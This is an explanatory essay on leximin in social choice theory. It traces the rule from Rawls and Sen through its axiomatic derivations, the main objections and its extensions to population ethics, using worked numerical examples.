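# Leximin: giving the worst-off absolute priority, in ethics and in AI fairness

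## What leximin says, and how it came from Rawls and Sen

Leximin is a rule for ranking outcomes by how well the people in them fare. The better of two outcomes is the one whose worst-off person is better off. If the worst-off fare equally well in both, we compare the second worst-off, then the third, and so on up to the best-off. Two outcomes that match at every position are equally good. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin". Maximin means maximizing the minimum, and "lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters agree.

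The rule belongs to social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how to rank options for a group based on facts about its members. The economist Amartya Sen gave the rule this form in 1970, building on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit those who have least.

### The rule and two simpler ones

Suppose the same three people could end up in any of three outcomes, where each number is one person's welfare: A = (2, 9, 9), B = (2, 3, 20) and C = (1, 30, 30). The utilitarian sum rule ranks outcomes by total welfare. Maximin ranks them only by the lowest welfare level and treats ties as equally good.

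| Rule | What decides | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | Totals of 20, 25 and 61 | C, then B, then A |
| Maximin | Lowest levels of 2, 2 and 1 | A and B tied, then C |
| Leximin | Lowest levels, then 9 in A against 3 in B | A, then B, then C |

Leximin and the sum rule rank these outcomes in opposite orders. Moving from A to C would raise two people by 21 units each and lower one person by one unit, but leximin ranks A above C because of that one-unit loss. Leximin would rank A above B even if the 20 in B were 20 million, because those two outcomes already differ at the second position.

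Formally, leximin compares outcomes x and y by sorting the welfare levels in each in ascending order, giving x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ and y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ. Outcome x is better than y if there is some position r at which xᵣ > yᵣ and xᵢ = yᵢ for every i < r. If the sorted lists are identical, x and y are equally good. Sen stated the rule in essentially these terms in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), adding that people who tie within an outcome may be listed in any order.

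Leximin sorts the numbers in each outcome and ignores which person each number belongs to, so it ranks (2, 9, 9) and (9, 9, 2) as equally good, though the first person would care a great deal which of them came about. Sen (1979) points out in *Equality of What?* that leximin settles conflicts between positions, such as worst-off and second worst-off, and that these are conflicts between particular people only when each person holds the same position in every outcome.

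Leximin compares positions beyond the first because comparing only the lowest level, as maximin does, can miss improvements. Between (2, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 9), one person gains and nobody loses, yet maximin ranks the two equally because the lowest level is 2 in both. This violates the Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Sen gives the difference between the two rules as the fact that only maximin can violate this principle. If some people gain and nobody loses, the sorted list rises at one or more positions and falls at none, so the first position at which the lists differ is higher in the outcome with the gains, and leximin ranks that outcome higher. Maximin violates the principle only by ranking such outcomes as tied. When everybody gains, the minimum rises too, so maximin also ranks the improved outcome higher.

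Leximin is not a rule of equality, since it ranks the perfectly equal outcome (2, 2, 2) below A, B and every other outcome in which some people have more than 2 and nobody has less. But Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, proved that in a society of two classes, raising the minimum as far as possible picks the same distribution as first keeping only the distributions from which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, then taking the one with the smallest gap. Among those distributions, one class can gain only if the other loses, so the one with the smallest gap also has the highest minimum. With three classes, the match needs further assumptions. For example, neither (2, 3, 20) nor (1, 9, 9) is better for everyone, and the first has the higher minimum while the second has the smaller gap.

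### From the difference principle to leximin

Rawls's version is the difference principle: social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999), Rawls illustrates it with entrepreneurs and unskilled workers. Someone born into the entrepreneurial class has better prospects than someone born into the class of unskilled workers. That inequality is justified only if reducing it would make the workers even worse off, for instance because the promise of high rewards leads entrepreneurs to do things that also improve the workers' prospects. The principle applies to a society's main institutions, not to single transactions, and it ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

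Like maximin, the plain difference principle doesn't rank options in which the worst-off are equally well off. Rawls mostly avoided this problem by assuming that people's prospects are "close-knit", meaning that nobody's can rise or fall without everybody else's moving too. If that holds, any change at the top also changes the bottom, so the worst-off are never tied while other people's prospects differ. But he granted that the assumption might fail, and for that case he stated a "lexical difference principle", which is leximin applied to representatives of social groups. It first maximizes the welfare of the worst-off representative person, then, for equal welfare at that position, the welfare of the second worst-off, and so on to the best-off.

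Rawls then set the lexical form aside. In the revised edition he calls it "unlikely to be relevant" in practice, because when large benefits to the better-off are available, there will surely be some way to pass part of them to the worse-off. This is a claim about how institutions work, and he asserts it more than he argues for it. It would also be of no use to Sen, who was studying how to rank every conceivable pair of outcomes, including pairs that no real economy would produce.

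Rawls and Sen worked out their versions alongside each other. In the preface to *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen thanks Rawls for reading the whole first draft, which dated from 1966–67, and mentions the seminar they taught with the economist Kenneth Arrow at Harvard in 1968–69. Rawls had the manuscript of his own book at that time, according to Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*. Sen's book came out first, and Rawls cites page 138 of it in a footnote where he introduces the lexical principle. Sen credited both books when he returned to the rule in 1976. So the priority of the worst-off is Rawls's idea, while the tie-breaking steps first appeared in print under Sen's name. It is hard to say how much of those steps came out of their conversations.

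The name "leximin" came later. In *Rawls versus Bentham* (1974), Sen still wrote of the "lexicographic version of the Rawlsian maximin rule", or LMR. Gilardone dates "leximin" to the 1976 paper, where Sen adopts it "for brevity, and not out of disrespect". Three years later he called it a convention of social choice theory. Rawls avoided the word "maximin" in his book because economists already used it for a rule of choice under great uncertainty, and he did not want readers to think his principle rested on an extreme fear of risk. But he was not consistent. Shenoy and Martin cite articles from 1974 in which he describes the principle in just that way.

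### Where Rawls's own principle differs

Many writers treat the difference principle and leximin as one thing. They differ in what they measure and in whom they count as worst-off.

Sen's rule, in its usual form, ranks levels of welfare. Rawls measures primary goods, the things he supposes any rational person wants whatever else they want: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The difference principle compares people by an index of these goods, regardless of how much satisfaction anyone gets from them. For years Sen wrote as if the "Rawlsian" position were about welfare. Gilardone finds that he first plainly acknowledged the difference in 1979, and quotes him recalling that he was the only defender of interpersonal comparisons of welfare in the Harvard seminar.

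Whether we measure welfare or primary goods can change who gets what. Sen imagines a disabled person who gets half as much welfare as someone else from any given income. To add numbers to his example, suppose the two have 30 units of income to divide, and the other person's welfare is the square root of their income. The sum rule gives the disabled person 6 units and the other 24, because the other person gets more welfare from the same income. Leximin gives the disabled person 24 and the other 6, which makes their welfare equal. If income is the only primary good at stake, the difference principle gives them 15 each, because the disability doesn't affect that measure. Rawls had argued in 1975 that such hard cases can distract moral judgment, and in the revised edition of his book he assumes that everyone's needs and capacities fall within a normal range. Sen, who quotes the 1975 remark in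 his lecture, still thought the result was hard on the disabled person, and replied that leaving disability out for fear of making one mistake may lead to the opposite mistake.

Leximin gives 24 units to the disabled person, but by the same calculation it would awkwardly give them to anyone who is hard to please. Sen's example is people who need champagne and caviar to reach the welfare that others get from a sandwich and beer. An index of primary goods avoids this problem, and Rawls defends the index by holding people responsible for their own ends.

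Leximin starts from the single worst-off person, whereas Rawls starts from a worst-off group. In *A Theory of Justice*, he roughly defines this group as either everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* gives his later definition, those in "the lowest income class with the least expectations". Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, stress that Rawls allows benefits to be added or averaged within the group, so one member's gain can make up for another's loss. In the 1971 edition, Rawls calls the result a "limited aggregative principle". The revised edition drops this phrase but keeps the book's two definitions of the group.

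One rule that Tungodden and Vallentyne describe shows how far this can depart from leximin. It adds up everyone's benefits, counting each person's only up to a threshold, say 10. (1, 10, 10) scores 21 and A, which is (2, 9, 9), scores 20. The rule therefore ranks (1, 10, 10) as more just, although its worst-off member has less, while leximin ranks A higher. So an objection to leximin that depends on one very badly off individual does not automatically apply to Rawls. However, Tungodden and Vallentyne also prove that such departures are much more limited under some natural definitions of the group.

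### Levels, gains and the weight of priority

Leximin depends only on which of two welfare levels is higher. Sen separates level comparisons, which judge whether one person is better off than another, from gain comparisons, which judge whether one person gains more from a change than another gains or loses. Leximin requires level comparisons and the sum rule requires gain comparisons, and either kind can be possible without the other.

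In the first case, only levels are comparable, so the numbers in A, B and C show only their order, and any relabelling that keeps that order is equally valid. For example, we can replace 1, 2, 3, 9, 20 and 30 with 1, 20, 21, 23, 24 and 25. The outcomes become A = (20, 23, 23), B = (20, 21, 24) and C = (1, 25, 25). Leximin still ranks them A, B, C. The totals are now 66, 65 and 51, which reverses the sum rule's ranking. The sum rule therefore gives no definite ranking when only levels are comparable.

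Suppose instead that only gains are comparable. The zero point of each person's scale is then arbitrary, so adding 40 to the first person's number in every outcome makes no meaningful difference. The totals become 60, 65 and 101, and the sum rule still ranks C first, then B, then A. But the first person is no longer the worst-off in any outcome, and leximin now ranks C first, then A, then B. As Sen observes, the two rules conflict only when both kinds of comparison are meaningful. A defender of leximin who accepts both has to explain why the level of the person who loses should take priority over the size of anyone else's gain.

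Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Usually the extra weight is finite, so a large enough benefit to the better-off can outweigh a loss to the worse-off. Rawls sketches a view of this kind, on which further benefits to a person have less social value as that person gains relative to others, and he concedes that it is "perhaps more plausible at first sight" than his own. Strict, or leximin, prioritarianism gives the worse-off absolute priority, so a loss to the worse-off can't be outweighed by gains to the better-off, however large the gains are or however many people receive them.

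A single choice often won't reveal which of these a person holds. Adding up the square roots of people's welfare, a mild form of priority, gives A, B and C scores of 7.4, 7.6 and 12.0, the same order as under the sum rule. Adding up −1/w for each person, where w is their welfare, favours the badly off much more strongly. The scores are then −0.72, −0.88 and −1.07, which ranks A first, then B, then C, as leximin does. The −1/w rule and leximin can disagree when more people gain. Suppose one person falls from 2 to 1, as in the move from A to C, while others rise from 9 to 30. The −1/w rule opposes this change if six people rise but approves it if seven do, whereas leximin opposes it however many rise.

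## Should the worst-off always win? The arguments for and against

### Justifying an inequality to the people at the bottom

Rawls's last defence of the difference principle rests on reciprocity. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he starts from an equal division of income and wealth, and objects to any arrangement in which the better-off do better at the expense of the worse-off. Otsuka tests this argument in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), using a society of two equally large groups. Under the difference principle, the less advantaged earn $50,000 and the more advantaged $75,000. With lighter taxes on high earners, they earn $40,000 and $100,000. An equal division would leave both groups poorer than either system does, because it would remove the reward for training and responsibility.

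Rawls pictures society cutting taxes step by step from the equal division. At first everyone gains. Once society reaches the difference principle, further cuts help the better-off only by hurting the worse-off, so society stops there. Otsuka replies that nothing obliges society to go through the tax rates in that order. Everyone would also gain from a direct switch from the equal division to the $40,000 and $100,000 system, and a later move to the difference principle would cost each of the better-off $25,000. Both systems are therefore mutually advantageous compared with equality.

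Otsuka still thinks the difference principle is right, but for a different reason, based on comparing people one pair at a time. A person on $40,000 can point out that the lighter taxes cost them $10,000 for the benefit of people who would have been ahead of them anyway. The better-off can complain of losing $25,000 under the difference principle, but not of ending up below anyone.

Otsuka uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel to show how comparing separate people differs from comparing one person's possible futures. A family with a healthy child and a disabled child can move to the city, where the children's welfare would be 20 and 10, or to a suburb, where it would be 25 and 6. The suburb has the higher total, but the disabled child, who would be better off in the city, has the stronger claim. If there is only one child, with an even chance of turning out healthy or disabled,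 the suburb is the better bet because expected welfare is 15.5 there and 15 in the city, and there is no second child to object. Rawls also argued for his principles by asking what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which place in society would be theirs. Otsuka objects that this method treats the two-child case as if it were the one-child case.

This is a good argument for giving the worse-off extra weight, but not for leximin, because the size of a loss still affects how strong a complaint is. Otsuka accepts this. In one of his cases, mechanics earn $50,000 under the difference principle in an economy built on information technology, and would earn $100,000 in an industrial economy with lighter taxes. People with mathematical skills would fall from $75,000 to $40,000. The mechanics would gain more from the switch than the others would lose. Otsuka still favours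 the difference principle here, because the switch would create a lower minimum and a wider gap, but he allows that much larger gains from lighter taxes could justify the switch. He therefore treats the difference principle as derived from a more basic concern with minimizing the largest complaint.

Comparing people pair by pair gives us a reason to ignore how many people are on each side, since each person's claim is considered separately, but no reason to ignore how much each person stands to lose.

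### Hammond equity and the axioms

Hammond equity, which takes its name from the economist Peter Hammond, removes size from the comparison. Suppose outcomes x and y differ only for two people, i and j, whose welfare levels satisfy

yᵢ < xᵢ < xⱼ < yⱼ.

Suppose a move from outcome y to outcome x makes person i better off and person j worse off, but i is worse off than j in both outcomes. Under Hammond equity, x is better, even if i gains a thousandth of a unit and j loses a million. The usual argument for this is egalitarian. Sen points out that the two levels in x lie between the two levels in y, so x is in an obvious sense the more equal outcome, and we can tell this without measuring the gaps.

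It is a short way from here to leximin. Compare (1, 99, 99) with (2, 3, 3):

| Outcome | Why it is better than the one above it |
|---|---|
| (1, 99, 99) | Starting point |
| (1.3, 2.9, 99) | Hammond equity: the first person gains 0.3, the second loses 96.1 |
| (1.6, 2.9, 2.9) | Hammond equity: the first person gains 0.3, the third loses 96.1 |
| (2, 3, 3) | Pareto: everyone gains |

If each outcome is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. The same argument applies with a million people at 99, but it takes more steps. They fall to 2.9 one at a time, and each time the worst-off person gains 0.6 millionths of a unit. Each step trades only one person's loss for the worst-off person's gain, but by the end all million have lost. If two outcomes tie at the lowest positions, we can leave the people there unchanged and start at the first position where the outcomes differ.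 The argument therefore leads to leximin and not just to maximin.

*On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) calls the version above "Strong Equity" and uses "Hammond equity" for a weaker version, in which x is at least as good as y. The chain works with either, because its last step, which relies on Pareto, is a strict improvement. In *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities*, Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017) replace Pareto with the opposite assumption, that society improves when someone's welfare falls. Hammond's transfers then lead to a rule that starts by lowering the welfare of the best-off.

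The general theorem is in the work of two economists, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies Hammond equity together with these three axioms:

- Strong Pareto: the Pareto principle from the previous section.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which position.
- Independence: the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's welfare in those two.

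D'Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin without assuming Hammond equity. They keep the other three axioms and vary the information that a rule may use. If only gains are comparable between people, the sum rule is the only rule left. Leximin is the only one left if only levels are comparable and the rule must satisfy two more axioms. The first, separability, requires that people unaffected by the choice not influence the ranking. The second, minimal equity, excludes only the mirror image of leximin, which gives absolute priority to the best-off.

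These mild axioms lead to an extreme rule because together they require all conflicts of a certain kind to be decided the same way. Suppose two people's interests conflict, and one of them is worse off in both outcomes. When only levels are comparable, all we know is the order of the four levels, which is the same in every such conflict. Separability stops us from deciding cases differently because of how anyone else fares. So either the worse-off person always wins or the better-off person always does, and minimal equity rules out the second possibility.

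How much this helps leximin depends on whether gains can be compared between people. D'Aspremont and Gevers argued that once we allow any comparisons between people, it is natural to assume that we can compare both levels and gains. Under that assumption, their second theorem no longer singles out leximin, and a defender has to argue for Hammond equity directly, as a moral claim.

### How much and how many

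Leximin is hard to accept in full as a moral claim. Sen objects that it ignores "how much" people gain or lose. It ranks (3, 2) above both (10, 1) and (4, 1), although the better-off person gives up seven units in the first case and only one in the second. It also ignores "how many" people are on each side, so the worst-off person's interests prevail over those of one other person or a billion.

In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, illustrates the point about size with specific cases. In one, two patients have pneumonia, but there is only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. In another, society can spend a surplus on teaching higher mathematics to a gifted person or on training a severely disabled person who would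 benefit only slightly. Harsanyi concludes that Rawls's theory discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone who is fortunate in wealth, health or talent.

Leximin's verdict in the pneumonia case depends on who counts as worse off. Suppose we measure welfare by length of life, both patients are 40, and the drug would give the healthy patient 40 more years or the cancer patient half a year. The possible lifespans, with the healthy patient's first, are (80, 40) and (40, 40.5). The lowest level is 40 in both, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of the healthy patient. But if the cancer patient is 39, the outcomes are (80, 39) and (40, 39.5), and leximin gives the drug to the cancer patient. A one-year difference in age then makes six months outweigh 40 years. Harsanyi's objection still applies to this version of the case, and may even be stronger. Rawls could reply that his principle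 is for institutions and not for hospital wards, but someone who uses leximin to rank every possible outcome can't give that reply.

### Trying to limit the priority

Most people who see merit in both sides will want to give the worse-off some priority, but not absolute priority. Sen considers a rule called leximin-2, which applies leximin only when a choice affects exactly two people. One worse-off person would take precedence over one better-off person, but not necessarily over a million. But leximin-2 entails full leximin if the rule must satisfy independence and rank outcomes for every possible pattern of welfare. The table above shows why, since every step except the last affects only two people. Ignoring the size of gains and losses in two-person conflicts therefore leads to ignoring the number of people affected in larger ones. We can avoid this by letting the size of gains and losses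 count in two-person conflicts, as finite weights do.

Rawls's own way of softening the priority was to give it to a group and let gains offset losses inside the group. Tungodden and Vallentyne proved that this achieves little under many definitions of the group. Suppose the group is everyone below the average. In both (1, 10, 30) and (2, 3, 30), it consists of the first two people. Adding up their benefits favours (1, 10, 30), where they have 11 between them instead of 5. But consider this sequence:

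(1, 10, 30) → (1.2, 10.1, 10.1) → (1.5, 2.5, 2.5) → (2, 3, 30)

At each step, everyone who is in the group before or after the change gains. Giving the group priority therefore makes each outcome better than the last, so (1, 10, 30) can't also be better than (2, 3, 30) unless the ranking is circular. In the middle of the sequence, everyone except the worst-off person is at the same level. They are all best-off, so the group contains only the worst-off person, whose gain determines which outcome is better.

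The theorem assumes that benefits to the group take priority over benefits to outsiders and that the ranking has no cycles. It also assumes that the cutoff never falls when nobody loses, that the best-off are outside the group whenever there is any inequality, and that the worst-off are in the group in both outcomes being compared. Under these assumptions, an outcome with a lower minimum can never be more just than one with a higher minimum. A cutoff at half the median, one of Rawls's suggestions, meets the conditions on the cutoff.

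As the earlier example with a threshold of 10 showed, an absolute cutoff escapes because everyone can be below it at once. A cutoff set a fixed distance above the worst-off person also escapes. If we count everyone's benefits only up to five units above the lowest level, (1, 5, 10) scores 12 and (2, 2, 10) scores 11, so the outcome with the lower minimum wins. However, the two outcomes have different cutoffs, 6 and 7, and Tungodden and Vallentyne are inclined to think a fair comparison should use the same one for both. The shared-cutoff rule they tried produced cycles, and they could not determine whether another rule would avoid them.

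We could also begin with the number of people affected instead of the size of their gains and losses. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man receiving painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him no matter how many people are watching. More generally, a large benefit to a very badly off person might outweigh a sufficiently small loss to each of any number of well-off people. This principle is much weaker than leximin, since a large loss to the well-off could still outweigh a small benefit to the worst-off.

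Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) show in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* that even this modest principle leads to maximin if we also accept replication invariance, which says that making the same number of copies of everyone in two outcomes doesn't change how they rank. The proof also assumes, less controversially, that an outcome is better if everyone gains, and that moving welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their order, does not make an outcome worse.

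Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, illustrate the problem with 500 people, of whom 100 are at 0 and 400 are at 200. Suppose it is an improvement to raise one person from 0 to 3 by taking one unit from each of the 400. Doing this for everyone at 0 takes 100 steps and leaves 100 people at 3 and 400 at 100. Replication invariance lets us judge the whole change by its effect on one person at 0, who gains 3 units, and four people at 200, who lose 100 each. Anyone who accepted the individual steps can't say that the starting point was better.

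Leximin's defenders accept this result. Finite weights avoid it because the first step is not an improvement when enough well-off people lose by it. Under the −1/w rule from the previous section, raising one person from 1 to 2 justifies taking one unit each from 4,900 people at 100, but not from 5,000. A defender of finite weights therefore has to say that the match should continue if enough people are watching.

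Another way to avoid the result is an absolute threshold, which allows trade-offs among people below a poverty line but lets no benefit above the line outweigh a benefit below it. The awkward cases then arise at the line, where a trivial gain to someone just below it would justify bringing everyone above it down to the line.

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to give up replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule that gives the best-off position a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on. It ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15. With two copies of everyone, it ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. The priority of the worst-off position grows with the population. They allow that this might make sense, since the same inequality leaves more people disadvantaged in a larger population, but they find replication invariance compelling and doubt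 that dropping it is a promising solution. Sakamoto (2025) drops it anyway in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*. He allows a small loss to one person when a large enough proportion of the population gains a lot, and proves that this is compatible with limited priority for the worst-off. Requiring a fixed number of gainers instead leads to a contradiction, even without replication invariance.

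Comparing complaints pair by pair, as Otsuka does, also has a problem, because it can rank outcomes in a cycle. Suppose a person's complaint against an outcome is how much less they get than in the other outcome, measured in square roots of welfare, and the outcome with the smaller maximum complaint is better. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that (1, 1, 15) then beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15). We can remove the cycle by measuring each complaint against the best the person could get in any available option. But an option can then be permissible when many others are available and impermissible when only one of those others remains. The three authors disagree about whether that is acceptable.

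### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested Rawls's thought experiment on students. They asked groups of five to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. Each group could maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. The experimenters then assigned each student a random place in a distribution that fitted the group's choice, and paid them accordingly. Frohlich and Oppenheimer report in *Choosing Justice* (1992) that roughly four groups in five chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to maximize the lowest income. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa ran the experiment in Poland and reported in 1991 that the guaranteed minimum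 was the most popular choice there too.

The students' favourite closely resembles what Rawls called restricted utility, which he regarded as the strongest rival to his own principle. Otsuka argues that it is also the rational choice for self-interested people with an equal chance of being anyone. In his two-group example, the lighter taxes give an average of $70,000, compared with $62,500 under the difference principle.

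These results are awkward for Rawls, who relied on what people would choose in such a position. They suggest that people want protection against a very bad outcome but won't accept unlimited losses elsewhere to improve the worst one. But the students were dividing modest payments, not choosing prospects for a whole life, and they knew that a random draw would decide their places, whereas Rawls's imagined choosers don't know the probability of ending up in any given place.

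Choices of this kind may also be weak evidence about justice. Sen questions whether prudent choice under imagined uncertainty is an adequate basis for moral judgment in real life, and Otsuka's one-child example gives a reason for that doubt. A student behind the veil weighs a chance of a high income against a chance of a low one, and both chances are the student's own. After the draw, the person at the bottom has only the low income, and somebody else has the high one.

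## Leximin when a choice changes who exists

Every comparison so far has involved the same number of people in each outcome. But policies on climate, health or family support also affect how many people are born. Leximin doesn't rank outcomes with different numbers of people, because it is defined only for lists of equal length. If we compare (9, 9) with (9, 9, 9), the lists agree at two positions and then one ends. Even to compare (9, 9) with (5, 5, 5), where the lowest levels differ, we first have to decide how to count a person who exists in only one outcome.

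Population ethics studies choices that affect who exists. By convention, a lifetime welfare of 0 is neutral, a positive one means the life is worth living, and a negative one means it is not.

### Why leximin can't accept mere addition

The field's best-known test is whether a theory avoids the repugnant conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984. This is the claim that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better, much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. The sum rule implies it, since enough small amounts add up to more than any given total. Most people want to avoid this conclusion, but most also find the mere addition principle plausible. Under this principle, adding a person with a life worth living does not make an outcome worse if nobody else is affected.

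*Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (Zuber, 2018) cites a 1998 proof by Carlson that mere addition, combined with a mild preference for equality, leads to something like the repugnant conclusion.

1. Add 9,990 people at 1. By mere addition, this is no worse.
2. Move all 10,000 people to 1.1. Total welfare rises from 10,990 to 11,000 and everyone is now equal, so this is better unless we favour the well-off.

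If betterness is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then an outcome with 10,000 people at 1.1 is better than one with ten people at 100.

Leximin makes this problem much worse, because it ranks the second step as an improvement however much welfare is lost. Suppose one person at 1 is added to the original ten at 100, and then all eleven are moved to 1.1. The lowest level rises, so the move is an improvement under leximin, although total welfare falls from 1,001 to 12.1. Anyone who accepts both leximin and mere addition must therefore prefer eleven people at 1.1 to ten at 100. Under the sum rule, it would take 910 people at 1.1 to be better than ten at 100.

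Finite weights fall in between. If we add up the square roots of people's welfare, 96 people at 1.1 are enough. Holtug's *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People* (2007) calls this the "super-repugnant conclusion", because the larger population can rank higher even with lower total welfare. Holtug still prefers prioritarianism to the sum rule, partly because of how it treats lives not worth living. Both views imply that enough lives just below 0 are worse than ten billion extremely miserable ones, but prioritarianism requires more of them. Leximin avoids that conclusion under every extension discussed below because the most miserable life decides the comparison.

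A supporter of leximin who wants to avoid the repugnant conclusion has to give up the mere addition principle. The proposed extensions of leximin differ in which additional lives make things worse.

### Critical-level leximin

In *Leximin population ethics* (1996), the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson studied two ways of extending leximin. They preferred critical-level leximin, which fills the missing places in the shorter list with a fixed number, the critical level. This is the welfare level at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. We then sort both lists again and apply ordinary leximin.

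Suppose the critical level is 5. To compare (9, 9) with (5.1, 5.1, 5.1), we add a 5 to the first list so that both have three entries. The lowest level in (5, 9, 9) is 5, which is below 5.1, so the population of three ranks higher.

The critical level must be the same for every population if we accept existence independence, the principle that people who exist and fare equally well in both outcomes should not affect the ranking. Suppose that adding someone at welfare level 5 to a population V is neutral. Then it is also neutral when another population, U, exists alongside V. Since V is the same in both outcomes, existence independence lets us remove it, so adding someone at 5 to U alone must be neutral too. *Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles* (Kamaga 2017) uses a version of existence independence for infinitely many generations.

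With a positive critical level, the rule avoids the repugnant conclusion. If the critical level is 5, ten people at 100 are better than any number at 1.1, since the missing people count as being at 5. But eleven people at 5.1 are better than ten at 100. Kamaga classes this as the "weak repugnant conclusion", in which the lives in the larger population are only slightly above the critical level. Zuber considers it a serious drawback that one additional person can be enough to make the larger population better.

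Changing the critical level eases one problem and worsens another. Lowering it brings the eleven lives closer to being barely worth living, while raising it widens the range of good lives that make the world worse when added. If the level is 5, adding someone at 3 to (9, 9) makes the world worse, even though the new person's life is worth living and nobody else is affected. A single life below the critical level can also outweigh everything above it, so a billion people at 100 and one at 4.9 are together worse than one person at 5.

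Critical-level leximin handles one case better than the sum rule with the same critical level. The sum rule adds up how far each person is above or below 5, so one person at −10 scores −15 and sixteen people at 4 score −16. It therefore ranks sixteen lives worth living below one miserable life. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the general form of this result the "very sadistic conclusion". Kamaga shows that critical-level leximin avoids it as long as the critical level isn't negative.

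### Comparing position by position

We could instead leave the gaps unfilled and compare the worst-off person in each population, then the second worst-off, and so on until one population has no one left to compare. Blackorby and colleagues call their rule of this kind positional-extension leximin. It allows the critical level to vary between populations.

A strict prioritarian might arrive at such a rule by refusing to add up different people's welfare. A good year can make up for a bad one within a single life, because the same person has both. But one person's happiness does not cancel another's suffering, and nobody experiences the total. On this view, the repugnant conclusion comes from adding up welfare that doesn't combine across people.

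This is a reason to reject both the sum rule and finite weights, since both add across people. It doesn't yet support leximin over other rules that don't add, such as one that gives absolute priority to the best-off. It also doesn't settle how to compare two populations when one list ends before the other. If we count a missing place as lower than any life, the longer list ranks higher, so adding someone at −3 to a population of one person at −5 is an improvement. If we count it as 0, the same addition makes things worse. Two strict prioritarians can therefore agree on every comparison settled before the shorter list ends and still hold different rules, only one of which could match the 1996 rule exactly.

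The choice does not affect the main problem. Compared position by position, (1, 3) beats (1, 2, 3) because the second worst-off person has 3 in the first and 2 in the second. Yet nobody is worse off in the larger population, and the additional person has a life worth living. In general, adding a person makes the outcome worse unless they are at least as well off as the best-off person already in it.

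A strict prioritarian can reply with the philosopher Jan Narveson's well-known idea that we should make people happy and are neutral about making happy people. But the position-by-position rule isn't neutral, because it ranks the world with the additional happy person as strictly worse. Narveson's idea may explain why there is no duty to create the person at 2, but not why creating them would be bad.

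The rule also violates existence independence. Adding someone at 2 to an empty world is an improvement if missing places count as 0 or lower, but adding the same person to (1, 3) is not. Parfit objected that average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare, could make the quality of life in ancient Egypt relevant to whether we should have children today. *The Monstrous Conclusion*, by Stroppa, raises this objection against theories that weight people by their rank. The objection also applies to this rule, since one very happy Egyptian would raise the standard that every later child has to meet.

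An obvious repair is to cancel any welfare levels that appear in both lists before comparing. Then (1, 3) against (1, 2, 3) becomes nobody against one person at 2, and the larger population wins. Unfortunately, this produces a cycle:

- (2) beats (1, 3, 3), because 2 is more than 1.
- (1, 3, 3) beats (3), because after cancelling a 3 we are left with two additional people whose lives are worth living.
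- (3) beats (2).

Critical-level leximin also lets us cancel shared levels, but it avoids cycles because a missing person always counts as being at the same level.

Critics usually complain that leximin ignores the size of gains. A strict prioritarian can reply that this is intended, because allowing any exchange rate between people may let us repeatedly sacrifice some of them for the rest. But leximin also permits repeated sacrifices, as in the earlier sequence that brought a million people down from 99 to 3.

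Another reply is practical. We can rarely identify the single worst-off person, so broad programmes for badly off people are more likely to reach that person than narrowly targeted ones, and their benefits may accumulate over time. This may well be right about policy, but it doesn't change how leximin ranks outcomes once we know who is in them. The reply also needs a further principle for choosing under uncertainty, which leximin doesn't supply.

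### One person against a hundred billion

Stroppa defines the Monstrous Conclusion as the claim that for any population there is a better one consisting of just one person. It implies, for example, that a world of a hundred billion people with excellent lives and no pain or oppression is worse than some world with one person living alone. This seems implausible, however happy that person is.

The name comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from other people's resources that the sum rule would require giving it everything. Nozick's case involves vast inequality and harm to the others. In Stroppa's case the others never exist, so we can't explain our reaction by pointing to victims or unfairness.

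Suppose the hundred billion people are all at 100. Under the sum rule, the lone person needs a welfare above ten trillion, which Parfit thought we could not imagine. Under a position-by-position rule, 101 is enough. If one of the hundred billion is at 50 and the rest are at 100, 51 is enough. This case is much more damaging for the position-by-position rule than for the sum rule, because the "monster" can be quite an ordinary person.

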